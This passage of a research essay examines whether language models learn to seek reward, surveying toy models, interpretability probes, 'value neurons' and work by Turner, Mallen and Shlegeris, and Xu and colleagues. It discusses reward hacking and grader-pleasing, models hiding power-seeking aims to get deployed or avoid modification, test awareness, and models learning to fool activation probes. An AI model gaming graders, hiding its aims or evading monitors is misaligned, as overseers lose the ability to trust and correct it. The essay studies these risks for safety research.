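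Turner also withdrew his argument that an agent can't come to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet have a concept of reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

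The 2026 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its supposed grader are the best evidence against the idea that models learn only the task. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim about seeking reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. In either case, it is worth searching a network's internals for a representation of what the grader rewards.

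*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a possible explanation of when reasoning about reward emerges. In its toy model, some attempts at a task involve thinking about reward and others don't, and training makes the kind that earns more reward more common. As an invented example, suppose 1% of attempts involve thinking about reward, and these earn 0.7 on average while the rest earn 0.6. In the simplest version of the model, the log-odds of thinking about reward rise by the difference, 0.1, per unit of training, so it takes about 46 units to reach half of all attempts. Ordinary skill at the task may improve enough before then that the other attempts earn just as much, which would stop the growth.

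If there are ten kinds of task, and a fifth of the growth in each carries over to each of the others, the log-odds rise 2.8 times as fast and the odds become even after about 16 units. In this toy model, more varied training therefore favours thinking about reward, provided that this habit helps and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Nobody has tested the model against real training, and it makes several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task by thinking about reward doesn't improve the ordinary skills for it, or vice versa.

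Wanting reward is also only one of several goals that would lead a model to get high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding model rewarded for passing tests and for its score from a reward model. A model that wants reward would do very well. So would a model that wants power after deployment and sees high scores as the way to get deployed. A model with the right mixture of narrower aims, such as passing every test, including the faulty ones, would also do very well. A model that wants to write correct code would get slightly less reward, though training may never be thorough enough to remove it.

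Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds goals closely related to reward-seeking, such as caring only about the rewards that follow from the current action. A probe for thoughts about reward could miss most of these goals. Researchers therefore need to consider several candidate goals and find situations where they lead to different behaviour. For example, developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one that seeks influence after deployment should refuse so that it isn't detected.

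### Learning after deployment

Dopamine neurons operate in an animal that is still learning. As *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out, people learn and act at the same time, whereas an agent whose training has ended only acts. A deployed language model usually receives no reward, so it does not need a signal that represents reward.

A language model doesn't need to represent its own prediction error, even during training, because the training program computes the error and adjusts the weights from outside. A brain has to do both with its own cells. Finding no prediction error for the training reward inside a policy is therefore weak evidence about whether reward is one of the policy's goals.

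A deployed model could still represent what a grader would reward, as it represents other facts about the world. It might also track how well its current task is going. If developers let deployed models continue to learn, as one participant in the discussion of Turner's 2025 essay expects, the models would receive rewards again and the comparison with dopamine would be closer. For now, researchers who want to see what reward does to a model should examine it at several points during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend.

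### Searching without a known candidate

Neuroscientists can identify dopamine neurons by the chemical they release, without knowing what the cells' activity tracks. Decades of earlier work had linked these neurons to reward, so Stauffer and colleagues could test a specific prediction on 83 of them. No comparable body of research links any part of a language model to reward.

Researchers therefore search the whole network, and a larger search finds more chance correlations. Even if the 131,072 numbers in the running state varied independently and had nothing to do with value, the strongest correlation with value across 200 responses would still be about 0.3. This is less of a problem for reward models, because researchers know which direction produces the score.

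### The scorer and the actor

In an animal, the cells that evaluate options and the cells that control movement belong to the same brain, so a value signal can influence the animal's choice. A reward model and a policy are separate networks, and developers can delete the reward model after training, so finding a value in the reward model doesn't show that the policy has it.

A formula for idealised training shows how far apart they can be. If developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, the best it can do is

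P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(r / β)

where P₀ is the starting policy's probability, r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Christian and colleagues found a reward model that scored "LOVE" 4.4 points higher in bold type. If β is 1, that difference multiplies the odds of the bold version by about 81. A policy that started out choosing bold 10% of the time would end up choosing it 90% of the time, but one that started at 0.1% would reach only 7.5%. In real training, a policy that never tried bold type might not change at all. The same bias in the scorer can therefore produce a strong habit in one policy and almost nothing in another.

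Rearranging the formula suggests that the reward can be recovered by comparing the policy's probabilities before and after training. Xu and colleagues used this comparison to choose among four candidate paragraphs in mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 63.5%, slightly worse than the 66.1% they got by choosing at random. This shows that the reward can be hard to recover from a policy. The policies may still have learned from the reward, because the formula holds only for ideal training and whole answers.

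A policy and its reward model can also share preferences that the policy did not learn from the reward model. Developers often build both on the same base model, and reward models inherit some preferences from their base. If both favour "freedom", the policy may have done so before the reward model was used to train it. Researchers could test this by training copies of one policy with reward models built on different base models, then checking whether the policies' preferences differ in the same way as the reward models' preferences.

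### Whose values

Hunger changes how much a monkey wants food, but an instruction can't suddenly reverse what it wants. A prompt roughly reversed what Gemma wanted, so a value found under one prompt may belong to the character the model is playing. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar problem without explicit role-play, in a model that cheated when writing code but behaved well in conversation.

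A decoded value could belong to the usual assistant, to the character in the prompt or to anyone the text describes. Berg and Kaiser's steering shifted the model's own choice even when the text was about Maya's experiences, which suggests that models don't always keep these separate. Researchers could test whose values a probe reads by writing conversations in which the user loves a subject, the assistant's character dislikes it and a third person doesn't care. If the probe's output matches the user's preference, it isn't reading the assistant's. The network may also have no values apart from those of its characters, in which case anyone making a claim about "the model's values" has to name the character and the prompt.

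A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a monkey choosing juice presumably can't do in the same sense. Højmark and colleagues cite an activation monitor that detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Values fitted to a model's choices in a test may therefore describe how it behaves when it thinks someone is grading it. If developers train a model on a probe's readings, the model may learn to change the readings without changing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal.

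### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu and colleagues say they chose both names by analogy. They found "value neurons" in four models, and on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. The name is accurate in the reinforcement learning sense, since these units predict future reward if a correct answer counts as the reward. But Xu and colleagues compare them to brain cells that represent the subjective value of options, and a chance of success isn't value in that sense.

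Their theoretical reason for expecting value neurons is also weaker than it looks. They start from a formula for an ideal policy,

log P(action) = (Q − V) / τ

where τ controls how random the choices are, and suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode value. But choices depend only on the difference Q − V, as in the rat example, so a capable policy needn't encode V. Xu and colleagues offer the formula as motivation rather than proof, and the evidence for the units has to come from the experiments.

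The word "neuron" also needs qualifying, because a brain cell is a physical object, whereas each of these units is one coordinate of the running state. In models of this type, rotating the coordinates and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave every output unchanged but spread the same information over many coordinates instead of 1% of them. The concentration that Xu and colleagues found is a real property of the trained network, but it depends on the axes they measured along.

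"Dopamine neuron" is the more misleading name for the units Xu and colleagues studied. Biologists identify dopamine neurons by their chemistry and had to discover that the cells track prediction errors. Researchers still dispute how well they do. Xu and colleagues selected their units for tracking prediction errors, so this tracking can't also be evidence that the units resemble dopamine neurons. There is also no sign that the units teach the network anything, as dopamine does in the brain according to the standard theory.

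The units haven't passed the usual test for a prediction error either. In the monkey experiments, dopamine neurons barely responded to a reward that arrived as expected. Xu and colleagues trained and evaluated their probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Their main results therefore don't show whether the units barely respond when nothing unexpected happens, so "progress units" would be a safer name.

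Xu and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of unit form a single reward system, because zeroing the value neurons in early layers stopped later dopamine neurons from predicting errors, while zeroing random units had little effect. But zeroing the value neurons, unlike zeroing random units, also ruined the model's mathematics. A network that can no longer follow a solution would lose track of its progress with or without a reward system. A fairer control would zero other units whose loss does as much damage to the model's mathematics, then check whether the later dopamine neurons can still predict errors.
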